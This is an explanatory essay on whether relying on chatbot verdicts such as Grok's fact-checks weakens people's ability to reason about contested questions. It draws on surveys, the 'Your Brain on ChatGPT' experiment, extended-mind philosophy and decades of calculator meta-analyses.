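# Does relying on AI verdicts erode people's ability to reason through contested questions?

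## What counts as an AI verdict, a contested question and a loss of reasoning

An AI verdict is the conclusion that an AI system states on a question, such as "this claim is false" or "the ban would do more harm than good". A contested question is one on which informed people disagree, because the evidence is mixed, because they trust different sources or because they hold different values. Chatbots now give such verdicts on a large scale. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Some people worry that those who accept the verdicts without question will lose the ability to work through contested questions themselves. Others think relying on the verdicts is much like using a calculator, or is a sensible use of a well-informed source. These views are hard to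 test without a clear idea of what a verdict is and what data would show a loss of reasoning.

### Verdicts, information and arguments

On 17 June 2025 a user of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. The reply, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025), opened with the verdict that "right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadly". It also contained information, such as the Capitol riot of 6 January and a mass shooting in El Paso in 2019. A follow-up reply added counts of 267 incidents and 91 deaths on the right, and 66 incidents and 19 deaths on the left. The exchange also included a short argument that left-wing violence often targets property and so kills fewer people. The first reply closed with a caveat that definitions of violence vary.

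A reader can check the counts against the studies they came from, and can test the argument by asking whether deaths are the right measure. A reader given only the verdict has nothing to check, and can only accept it, reject it, or look for the reasons.

Elon Musk, who owns X, called the answer "objectively false" and promised to work on it. The New York Times later put the same question to Grok under the instructions that its maker, xAI, had given it at different dates, as The Decoder reported in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Under the May instructions, Grok declined to answer. Under those from early July, it answered that the left had been linked to more violent incidents. The instructions had changed in those weeks, while the record of violence since 2016 had hardly changed. Someone who kept only the verdict would therefore have believed something different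 depending on the month.

Design choices also partly determine whether a chatbot offers a verdict. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, lists giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics as a default that businesses using the model can turn off.

When X users ask Grok whether something is true, it almost always gives a verdict but usually doesn't name or link to a source. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests asking some version of "is this true?" from January and February 2026. Across the 24,439 posts in their final sample for which they recovered an answer, Grok's verdict was "true" for 40.0%, "false" for 37.9% and mixed for 20.0%, and it declined to give one for 2.1%. The mixed share may be too high, since the AI model that sorted the replies chose "mixed" more often than human coders did. Only 30.4% of the answers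 named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave only the verdict. The median response time was 59 seconds.

### Three kinds of contested question

The question about political violence is partly a request for a number. *In blaming left for political violence, JD Vance ignores long-term trends* (Sherman, 2025), a piece for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, explains why the numbers differ. The US government has no single official definition of political violence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, counts attacks and plots. It attributes 13 deaths over the past decade to left-wing attackers and 112 to right-wing ones, but it also finds more left-wing than right-wing attacks in the first half of 2025, based on four attacks and one disrupted plot. The libertarian Cato Institute counts only deaths, starting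 in 1975. The two also disagree about individual cases. Cato classed the suspect in the 2025 shooting of two Israeli embassy staff as left-wing, while CSIS described the motive as ethnonationalist. The Washington Examiner's *Liberals rely on skewed studies to claim right-wing violence is more common* objects that leaving out the attacks of 11 September 2001 raises the right's share of killings in Cato's data from 11% to 63%.

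These quarrels rest on disputed facts that someone could settle. For example, "how many people did right-wing attackers kill?" has a correct answer once researchers fix the definition, the dates and the rule for classifying attackers, and they can then score people's answers against it.

Policy choices on mixed evidence are harder to score. Sherman notes that President Trump designated antifa, a loose left-wing movement, as a domestic terrorist organisation. Whether such designations reduce attacks is a factual question, and researchers could score a forecast about it once the results came in, though the results may never be clear. The choice also depends on how much liberty a person would trade for safety. Researchers can score whether people read the evidence correctly, but there is no agreed way to score the option they pick.

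Researchers have no agreed answers against which to score people's conclusions on moral disagreements, such as whether protesters may ever destroy property. Even if moral questions have correct answers, as many philosophers think, nobody can produce them in a form that both sides accept. Researchers can still score the reasoning, for example by checking whether a person sees the main objections or applies the same principle when the protesters belong to the other side.

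Many everyday questions mix facts with value judgements. To decide whether one event was more violent than another, people have to count violent acts and also judge whether a burnt shop belongs on the same scale as a death. An experiment that uses questions with known answers is therefore directly relevant to disputed facts and the factual parts of policy. It is relevant to moral disagreement only if the same skills carry over, which needs separate evidence.

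### The parts of reasoning

"Reasoning through" a question is too broad to measure all at once. It consists of at least six abilities or habits, each of which can be tested in some way.

| Part of reasoning | A possible measure | Does it need a known answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding considerations | Count the distinct, relevant points a person lists on each side | No |
| Judging sources | Compare a person's ratings of several sources with experts' ratings | Partly |
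| Weighing opposed evidence | Show two conflicting studies of unequal quality and see which way belief moves | Partly |
| Building an argument | Have graders mark an essay without knowing who used AI | No |
| Knowing how sure to be | Compare stated confidence with the share of answers that are right | Yes |
| Persisting | Record how long a person works before giving up | No |

Different aspects of reasoning can change in different directions. After using a chatbot for a month, a person might list more considerations but give up sooner on hard questions, and a single overall score would not show either change.

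The Brier score is a standard measure of how well people know how sure to be. If a person gives a claim probability *p*, and *o* is 1 when the claim turns out true and 0 when it turns out false, the score is (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. If only 60% of the claims are true, someone who says 90% every time averages 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

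Tests of how well people sort true claims from false ones should measure discernment, which is separate from a general tendency to believe or doubt. A simple measure is the share of true claims a person accepts minus the share of false claims they accept. Suppose a person accepts 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. After many warnings about misinformation, they accept 60% and 10%. The difference is still 50 points, so they have become more sceptical but no more discerning. A test with only false claims would have recorded an improvement, because the person accepted fewer of them.

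Among the posts that users asked Grok to check and that it judged true or false, Wack and Warren found that 51.4% of the verdicts were "true". If those verdicts are roughly right, a user who disbelieved every post they felt like checking would be wrong about half the time. When Wack and Warren gave Perplexity a sample of the posts, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones, which supports that assumption.

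### Offloading, deskilling and dependence

The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert defined cognitive offloading in 2016 as the use of physical action to reduce the mental effort a task demands. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) gives counting on the fingers and writing a note as examples. People can also offload parts of their thinking onto one another, and *Can you help me?* (Armitage and Redshaw, 2024) notes that they did so long before they had devices.

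Asking Grok whether a claim is true is offloading, then, but offloading is not in itself a loss, because it can free the mind for something else. According to *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, Storm and Stone found that saving one list of words on a computer reduced its interference with learning the next. But *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports that offloading diminishes memory as well as boosting performance.

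Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. A reporter who used to trace every statistic to its original study might, after three years of asking a chatbot instead, no longer notice when two studies count different things. A fifteen-year-old who has asked a chatbot from the start may never learn to notice. That is a separate harm, and it is harder to detect because the teenager has no earlier, higher score for comparison. Researchers can detect it only by comparing such teenagers with pupils who learned without a chatbot.

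Epistemic dependence means holding a belief on grounds that someone or something else has but the believer lacks. Almost anyone who believes the CSIS figure of 112 deaths depends on the researchers who classified the cases. This dependence does not require a loss of skill, since a criminologist who could redo the classification may still trust the figure to save a month's work. So a test of ability cannot show whether someone is epistemically dependent, and evidence that people depend on AI for a belief does not show that they have become worse at reasoning.

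### The removal test

To find out whether using AI has changed what people can do alone, researchers have to take the AI away. In a removal test, they compare people who have worked with AI and then lost access to it with people who never had it. In a careful version, researchers assign participants to groups at random, so that the groups start out alike on average. Everyone first sits a test without AI. One group then practises with a chatbot, while the control group practises on the same questions without one. Finally, everyone sits a new test without AI.

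The scores below are invented, and are out of 100.

| Group | Before (no AI) | During practice | After (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 50 | 75 (with AI) | 52 |
| Control group | 50 | 58 (no AI) | 60 |

The AI group scores 17 points higher during practice, but scores earned with AI don't measure people's ability without it, because they reflect the person and the chatbot together. If the chatbot alone would score 75, a participant who pastes in all its answers also gets 75, whether their own ability has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

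A researcher who had only the AI group's row would see a rise from 50 to 52 and report no harm and perhaps a small benefit. But the control group gained ten points from practice, so the estimated effect of having the chatbot is (52 − 50) − (60 − 50) = −8 points. On average, the AI group in this example missed out on learning but lost no skill. Deskilling would look more like a fall to 44 in the AI group while the control group held at 50.

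Without a control group, a study can also appear to show harm that AI didn't cause. If both groups had dropped to 46 because the final test was harder, the AI group's scores alone would have looked like evidence of damage.

Even a well-run removal test can be interpreted in more than one way. People who have just lost a helpful tool may try less hard for an hour, and their effort might recover by the following week. A second test some weeks later would help to distinguish this from a lasting loss of reasoning ability. The result also depends on what the control group does, since a chatbot may compare well with a search engine but badly with a good textbook. And if the chatbot supplies verdicts, information and arguments together, researchers cannot tell from a drop in scores which of them caused it. To isolate the effect of the verdict, they would need one group that sees only conclusions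 and another that sees only the supporting material.

Much of the early research on AI used no test this direct. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) gathered 584 empirical papers from searches that ended in August 2025. Only 21 concerned AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. How mentally lazy or sharp people feel may not match how well they reason. The review also covered only harms, so it cannot show the balance of good and bad effects. A removal test can check its suggestion that digital tools raise short-term performance at the possible expense of unaided thinking.

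### How people use AI for politics

Researchers only partly know how often people ask AI for verdicts on political questions, as opposed to information or help with a task. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) sorted 248,935 political messages from users by purpose. Users sought information or an explanation in 64.7% of the messages, asked for help drafting text in 13.0%, and asked for documents to be processed, such as summarised or translated, in 11.8%. They expressed an opinion or made an argument in only 9.4%.

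The messages come from three public collections holding 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. About three quarters of the conversations are from WildChat, which recorded people who used public ChatGPT services and agreed to the release of their chats. LMSYS-Chat covers visitors to a site for comparing models. ShareChat consists of conversations that users chose to make public, where opinion and argument reached 25.0% of political messages. None of the three is a random sample of AI users or voters. The "political" category is also broad and includes questions about how a welfare benefit works and requests to draft a complaint to a government office. In WildChat, elections and voting made up 4.8% of political conversations.

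Zu found political content in 2.6% of WildChat conversations with one user message and in 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Zu takes this as a sign that people use chatbots more to work through political problems than to look up single facts. That may be right, but some of the rise occurs because Zu counts a conversation as political if any one message is, which gives longer conversations more chances to qualify.

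The main difficulty in using these data to study AI verdicts is that the information-seeking category, the 64.7%, counts fact-checking together with other questions. It includes both "What would this ballot measure do?" and "Is the senator's claim true?", and Zu gives no separate figure for requests for a verdict. Zu also coded only what users typed, so the data do not show what the chatbots replied or whether anyone changed their mind.

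## The view that reliance on AI weakens reasoning

People who hold this view think that reasoning is a skill maintained through practice, and that AI verdicts take away the chances to practice it. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI safety research has overlooked the resulting risk of deskilling. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on deskilling, though a keyword search can miss papers that use other terms.

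The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People keep up their ability to reason through effortful practice.
2. An AI verdict arrives before a person has made the effort, so people who rely on verdicts practise less.
3. People do not notice the loss, or do not make up for it by practising elsewhere.
4. Therefore their ability to reason without AI falls, including their ability to check the AI.

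All three premises are empirical, and any of them could be false. Someone who argues with a chatbot's verdict may practise reasoning more than before, and someone who notices their skills declining may go back to reading the original studies. Whether a decline would matter is partly a value judgement, since a person who always has access to AI might not mind it. Losing the ability to check AI verdicts is harder to dismiss. Someone who has forgotten long division can still trust a calculator, which is almost never wrong, but someone who can no longer weigh evidence can't tell whether Grok's July verdict on political violence was better or worse than its May answer.

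The first premise has good support for learned skills. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) summarises a review by the psychologists Trent Cash, Megan Kelly, Brooke Macnamara and Evan Risko, who separate learned skills, such as flying a plane or solving algebra problems, from basic abilities such as working memory. Learned skills tend to decay without practice. Basic abilities respond little to training on particular tasks, and the reviewers expect offloading to leave them mostly unchanged. Judging sources and building arguments look more like learned skills, so on this account they are at risk even if general intelligence is not. However, the skill of weighing conflicting studies may fade at a different rate from skill at algebra, where problems have right answers.

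### How the loss could happen

The simplest mechanism is lost practice. Suppose a parent wants to know whether banning phones in schools improves results. Without AI, the parent might find two studies, see that they conflict, work out that one compared very different schools, and give it less weight. A parent who asks an AI for a verdict skips these steps. Skipping them once does no harm, but someone who routinely asks might weigh conflicting studies twice a year instead of twenty times.

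*PAUSE* (2026) analyzes 3.2 million student interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI can easily do, and this drop had a lasting negative effect on their results in later supervised tests of what they had retained. This fits the lost-practice account, but remembering what a tutor taught is quite different from weighing a disputed policy.

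AI may also lower how much effort people think a question deserves. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, suggest that repeated use trains a habit of taking each problem straight to the AI. After getting many answers in a minute, people start to find half an hour with two conflicting studies excessive. The paper draws on psychologist John Anderson's theory that people adapt to the immediate rewards and drawbacks around them. If a course or a job rewards quick answers and rarely penalises shallow ones, delegating is a reasonable response. Warning people that AI makes mistakes would then do little, because it wouldn't change the rewards. This mechanism affects people's willingness to reason before it affects their ability, so it might reverse quickly once the rewards change.

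People may also overestimate their own competence, because a clear explanation is easy to follow and they can mistake following it for being able to produce it. Choudhuri and colleagues cite work by James Prather and others in which students who programmed with AI felt more confident and finished faster, sometimes with better work, but had trouble debugging their programs and explaining their own solutions. Those students could discover gaps in their understanding when their programs failed to run. Someone who overrates their grasp of immigration policy may never get a comparable signal, which makes the third premise more plausible for contested questions than for schoolwork.

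Finally, reliance may grow as skill falls. A less skilled person takes longer to work unaided and gets worse results, which makes the AI more attractive, so they practise even less. Choudhuri and colleagues call this a "cognitive debt cycle".

### Moral skill

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor applied a version of the practice argument to morals. Vallor follows Aristotle in holding that people learn moral judgement much as they learn a craft, through repeated practice in real situations. Moral skill is not the same as virtue, because a person can know how to comfort someone and not care to. But virtue requires moral skill, and people may never develop it if machines take over the situations in which they would practise. Vallor's cases include autonomous weapons, which could remove soldiers' decisions about when to use force, and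 robots that care for the sick. Vallor did not think decline was inevitable, and "upskilling" in the title refers to the possibility that technology could help people develop moral skills.

The argument also applies to AI verdicts. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to dismiss an employee whose work has slipped while she cares for a dying parent. To decide well, the manager has to notice that colleagues are covering the missed shifts, remember what the company promised, and judge how much each should count. A manager who asks a chatbot "should I dismiss her?" and acts on the answer gets no practice at this, but one who uses the chatbot to find overlooked considerations before deciding may get more practice than before.

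Vallor makes a philosophical argument and does not measure whether moral skill declines in this way. As with other moral questions, a test would have to score the manager's reasoning rather than the decision.

### The feedback loop in numbers

A simple model shows how reliance and falling skill could reinforce each other. Let *S* be a person's skill, from 0 to 100, and let *r* be the share of contested questions they hand to AI. Each year they gain 10 points times the share they work through themselves, and lose 10 points times the share they hand over:

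*S* next year = *S* + 10(1 − *r*) − 10*r*

Suppose also that less skilled people rely on AI more, so that *r* = 1 − *S*/100. The numbers are invented. Someone who starts the year with a skill of 55 hands 45% of questions to AI, gains 5.5 points, loses 4.5, and ends the year at 56.

| Year | Ana's skill | Ana's share handed to AI | Ben's skill | Ben's share handed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | 45% | 45.0 | 55% |
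| 1 | 56.0 | 44% | 44.0 | 56% |
| 2 | 57.2 | 43% | 42.8 | 57% |
| 3 | 58.6 | 41% | 41.4 | 59% |

The gap between them grows from 10 points to more than 17 in three years. By year ten Ben is at 19. If he had kept handing over 55%, he would be at 35, so the loop accounts for 16 points of his decline. All of this depends on the assumption that people rely on AI more as they get worse. If Ben noticed the drop and went back to working through half the questions himself, his skill would stop falling.

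Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, build a more elaborate model from equations that psychologists use to study ageing. *X* is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason in new situations. *Y* is crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has learned. Both are on the scale of an IQ test, where 100 is average. Without AI, the yearly changes are:

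change in *X* = 7.566 − 0.2086*X* + 0.1026*Y*

change in *Y* = 2.568 − 0.1353*Y* + 0.1320*X*

Each ability supports the other, and the two settle at about *X* = 87.7 and *Y* = 104.5. The model represents the effect of AI as a change in the coefficients. For example, offloading might shrink the coefficient 0.1320, which represents how much a person's reasoning adds to their knowledge.

Suppose AI cuts that coefficient by a tenth, an arbitrary amount, to 0.1188. Over the first three years, knowledge (*Y*) falls to 103.4, 102.4 and then 101.5, while reasoning (*X*) hardly changes, reaching 87.4. Less knowledge gives a person less to reason with, and weaker reasoning then adds less knowledge, so both keep falling until they settle at about *X* = 80.3 and *Y* = 89.5. The small cut eventually causes a large fall, but a three-year study of reasoning would detect little of it.

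If AI instead raises the same coefficient by a tenth, the same equations settle at about *X* = 96.6 and *Y* = 122.6. We therefore can't learn from the model whether AI weakens reasoning, because the modellers chose the direction of AI's effect. Jolakoski and colleagues varied these effects rather than estimating them from data, and got decline, improvement or mixed results depending on the values. In one set of runs, AI hindered fluid reasoning but also strengthened fluid reasoning's contribution to knowledge. Both abilities ended up higher only when the second effect was, in proportion, about 1.9 times the first.

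The model also assumes that human and machine abilities fit on one scale. It leaves out differences between people and does not let them choose how much to use AI. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models people who choose what fraction of demanding steps to hand over to AI and how much to practise without help. It does not count using AI purely as a tutor or a source of feedback as reliance, so even this model of decline does not treat every use of AI as harmful.

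Jolakoski and colleagues know of no multi-year data on people's abilities under sustained AI use from which to draw realistic values. The early evidence for the erosion view came from one-time surveys and one small experiment.

### What the surveys found

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK, recruited mainly through social media. The 23 questions covered how often they used AI tools, how much they offloaded to digital devices, and their critical thinking, measured partly by self-ratings. People who used AI more had lower critical thinking scores. The paper gives the correlation as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is 24% or 46% depending on the table.

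Younger participants used AI more and scored lower, while more educated participants used it less and scored higher. Age and schooling could explain part of the correlation. A regression that controlled for education still linked heavier AI use to lower scores, but people who find critical thinking difficult may turn to AI for that reason. The sample was also unusual, since 48% of the participants had doctorates.

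In the regression, relying on AI for decisions, the measure closest to accepting verdicts, predicted *higher* critical thinking once the other measures were held constant. This may be a side effect of including several overlapping measures of AI use at once. Even so, the study is weak evidence about verdicts in particular. In a *Correction* (2025), Gerlich replaced a table that had duplicated another one and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The table that the paper cites for AI's effect on critical thinking still has no row for AI use, only rows for education, gender, occupation and age.

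In a 2025 survey, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. According to Jolakoski and colleagues' summary, workers who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, and those who trusted it more reported less effort on several kinds of mental activity. These answers describe how people remember thinking during a task, not how well they would reason without AI afterwards. Some workers may also have been right to check less, if the AI was reliable at the task.

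Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated their own use of AI, their trust in it, and three habits of thought across their coursework. In the fitted model, a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would be 0.66 standard deviations below average in reflection, meaning how far students monitor and question their own understanding. The figures were 0.41 for critical thinking and 0.21 for the need to understand why something works.

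The pattern was the same for students in earlier and later years, and for those with less and more experience of AI. This is some evidence that people don't learn to use AI well simply by using it. Students who enjoyed technology, were comfortable with risk and felt confident with computers used AI more and, through that use, reported less engagement. These students seem to rely on AI partly because they like it and feel able to handle it, whereas Ben in the model relies on it because he is less skilled.

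The survey can't show that AI use caused the differences. Incurious students may be more willing to hand over their coursework, and Choudhuri and colleagues say they report associations rather than causation. The survey also relies on students' ratings of their own thinking, which AI use may distort. If AI makes people overestimate their competence, heavy users may rate their own thinking too highly, and the survey would understate the harm. Heavy users who feel guilty about using AI might rate themselves too harshly, and the survey would overstate it.

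### The essay-writing experiment

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 54 people from universities around Boston to three groups of 18, which avoids the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with Google search without AI answers, and the third with no tools. Each person wrote three essays over four months, with 20 minutes for each. The topics came from a US college entrance exam. Most were questions of value, such as whether loyalty requires unconditional support and whether fortunate people have a greater duty to help others, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to contested questions.

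The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp and estimated connectivity, which is roughly how well activity at one electrode predicts activity at another. Connectivity was strongest in people writing without tools and weakest in those using ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

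Most of these results describe people during or just after AI use. Someone who pastes in a paragraph will have trouble quoting it, whether or not their reasoning has changed. The fourth session came closer to testing how people perform once AI is taken away. Eighteen people returned, and those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, while those who had worked without tools now used it. The former ChatGPT users showed less brain connectivity than the group without tools had reached in its later sessions, but more than that group had shown in its first. If connectivity reflects skill at all, this looks more like missed practice than lost ability. Teachers and an AI judge also gave high scores to the essays the former ChatGPT users wrote without it.

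Connectivity is a doubtful measure of skill. Kosmyna said in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025) that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can be a sign of engagement, inefficiency or overload. In the same article, the neuroscientist Adam Green pointed out that people in the fourth session were rewriting essays on topics they had already covered, which may use different mental resources than writing about a new topic.

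Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) make more detailed criticisms in a comment on the study. They calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for their number. With that many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. The brain results were also inconsistent, and in one frequency band the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group without tools. The study's paper also contradicts itself about quoting in the fourth session, reporting opposite results in two places.

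Stanković and colleagues also question whether quoting a sentence is a good test of thinking. Summarising their arguments would have been a better test, and the interviewers asked participants to do this, but the study reports no results for that question. The search group did as well at quoting as the group without tools, so relying on an outside source did not by itself impair recall. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's problems extend beyond technical ones to its underlying idea of cognition.

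The researchers have been more cautious than much of the coverage. In their FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT" (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann answer "No!" when asked whether AI is making people dumber, and ask journalists not to write of "brain rot" or "damage". The preprint's abstract refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills", but the project website mentions only exploring "any potential changes". The website also lists limitations, including the small local sample and the use of one chatbot and one kind of task. Neither the FAQ nor the website addresses the statistical criticisms that Stanković and colleagues later made.

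## The view that AI is one more mental aid, tested on calculators, satellite navigation and search

In the essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who used Google search could quote their own essays about as well as people who used no tools. Someone who sees AI as one more mental aid would expect that. On this view, people have always done part of their thinking with aids such as tally sticks, maps, ledgers and encyclopaedias. Each aid meant they practised some task less and had more time and attention for harder ones. If a chatbot can explain in a minute why two studies of school phone bans conflict, a parent can spend the evening on something the studies don't cover, such as whether her son needs a phone to get home safely.

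People who hold this view accept that skills fade. A bookkeeper who works in spreadsheets probably adds up a column by hand more slowly than bookkeepers did before spreadsheets. But they deny that the loss spreads beyond the task the aid has taken over, and they point out that earlier predictions of a general decline in thinking were wrong. Researchers can test this view by taking an aid away. If it is right, people should be about as good at the wider subject as if they had never used the aid, though perhaps rusty at the part they handed over.

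### From Plato to the extended mind

The fear of mental aids goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC. In it, Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth offered writing to King Thamus as a remedy for forgetting. Thamus replied that writing would make people more forgetful, because they would stop exercising their memories, and that readers would seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a text can't answer questions and only repeats itself.

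Thamus may have been right about memory, since few people today could recite an epic poem. But Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that hardly anyone thinks literacy has weakened human thought. The comparison with AI is looser than it looks, because writing preserves an argument that somebody still has to compose and the reader still has to follow. The complaint that texts only repeat themselves also doesn't apply to chatbots, which answer questions. That could make a chatbot a better aid to reasoning than a book, or a more complete replacement for reasoning.

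In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the mental-aid view its best-known philosophical defence. They imagined two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, a case that *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks up the address in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

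They based this on what they call the parity principle, which *Situated Psychology* quotes. They argue that when an object does a job we would unhesitatingly count as thinking if it took place inside someone's head, the object's work is part of that person's thinking, wherever the object is.

If they are right, a removal test may be unfair. Asking Otto for the address without his notebook would be like asking Inga after numbing part of her brain. Someone who reasons well with a chatbot would count as a good reasoner, and a low score without it would show that she had lost part of what she reasons with.

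Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that humans naturally build thinking systems out of brains and outside resources, and that people will have to learn when to trust the new ones. In an interview that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI, and says outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. New Scientist reports that Clark also worries that people who think with online services become vulnerable if a power cut or a cyberattack takes those services offline.

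Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind only because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. Margondai and colleagues argue that the last condition is a problem for AI. Chatbots make enough mistakes that a sensible user checks them, so a chatbot used well is something people consult, not a part of their minds. The chatbots that best fit Clark and Chalmers's conditions would be the ones whose verdicts people accept automatically, which is the habit that most worries people who fear AI will erode reasoning.

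Otto also wrote the notebook himself. Clark and Chalmers noted that he had consciously endorsed each entry at some point, though they were unsure whether this was essential. Someone who asks Grok which side has been more violent gets a conclusion they may never have considered, and xAI can change it without telling them. A 2019 University of Waterloo experiment, described in New Scientist, showed that people can miss such changes. Volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it, and when a word they hadn't typed appeared on the list, they were highly confident that it had been there all along.

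Even Clark does not count every link to an outside store of information as an extended mind. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy by searching 58 of his publications. They concluded that the language model and the publications did not together make up an extended thinking system.

The extended mind argument is about what should count as thinking. Even if Otto's notebook counts as part of his memory, he can't find the museum without it. Whether people who use an aid get worse at working without it is an empirical question, and there are decades of evidence on it from older technologies. AI researchers have made little use of that evidence. When Žnidarič and colleagues mapped the citations among the papers in their review, they found that the recent work on AI was almost entirely disconnected from the main body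 of work on smartphones, multitasking and social media.

### Calculators

Calculators provide the best evidence, because education researchers ran removal tests on them for decades. In a typical study, one class learned mathematics with calculators and another learned the same material without them, then both took a test without calculators. Many teachers were wary of calculators. In 1982, fewer than 20% of US elementary teachers and fewer than 36% of high school teachers allowed pupils to use them in mathematics lessons.

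Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cover most of the research on pupils' use of calculators. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986, and Aimee Ellington combined 54 more in 2003. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reports both sets of results as effect sizes. An effect size is the calculator group's average score minus the control group's, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out pupils' scores are.

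| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, tested without calculators | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, tested with calculators | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 | +0.20 |

An effect of +0.14 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and −0.02 is close to no difference. So on average, pupils who had learned with calculators could calculate without them about as well as other pupils. They did much better when they could use calculators in the test, but that row shows the combined performance of pupil and calculator. NCTM's *Calculator Use*, in which the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics synthesised nearly 200 studies, also found no harm to pupils' skills. The council is not neutral, having encouraged calculators in classrooms since 1974, but its conclusion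 agrees with the others.

However, Hembree and Dessart found that calculators did harm in Grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten, with an effect of −0.15 across seven studies. Hodgen found a similar pattern in international test results from 2007. In Year 5, the English equivalent of Grade 4, pupils scored lower in countries that let them use calculators freely than in countries that restricted or banned them, while in Year 9 they scored higher. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak by itself, but it is consistent with the experiments.

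*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000), the dissertation that preceded the 2003 article, breaks down results from 53 studies from 1984 to 2000 by ability. On pencil-and-paper computation, low-ability pupils who had used calculators did better than their controls (+0.30), and mixed classes did about the same (+0.08). High-ability pupils seemed to do worse (−0.31), but their results varied so much between studies that Ellington treated the average as descriptive only. Pupils who had used graphing calculators also did worse at computation on paper (−0.27), though two more studies with no effect would have made that result statistically insignificant. Hembree and Dessart had found no benefit for weaker pupils, so the pattern by ability is not settled.

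A natural explanation for the Grade 4 result is that nine-year-olds are still learning the arithmetic that the calculator does for them. Marilyn Suydam, who ran a US information centre on calculators, concluded in 1979 that they did no harm to pencil-and-paper skills if pupils had learned the basics first. Ellington thought that children in kindergarten to second grade should use calculators only for experiments and recreation, because they were still learning basic computation. The meta-analyses support this explanation but don't prove it, because a pupil's grade is only a rough guide to what they have already learned.

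In most of these studies, teachers also went on teaching arithmetic while pupils used calculators. The result is therefore roughly that people who use a calculator keep the skill if a teacher makes them practise, which is a weaker finding than that people keep it after they stop calculating.

The Calculator-Aware Number project, run in England in the 1980s, took this furthest. Teachers encouraged primary pupils to work out their own methods of mental calculation, taught them to break numbers into easier parts, and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. Pupils in a control group had daily "quickfire" sums and lessons in approved written methods. In a 1998 follow-up that Hodgen and colleagues describe, Kenneth Ruthven found that pupils from the project schools were more fluent in arithmetic and used calculators less often than the control pupils. How often pupils have access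 to calculators also seems to matter, since a long-running English study found lower attainment both where they rarely had access and where they had it on most days.

There is modest support for the claim that the effort an aid saves goes to harder work. In a 1981 review that Ellington summarises, Suydam reported that pupils with calculators tried a wider range of methods and were more willing to attempt difficult problems, although they scored no higher on problem-solving tests. Ellington's dissertation, however, found a small gain in problem solving on tests taken without calculators (+0.12).

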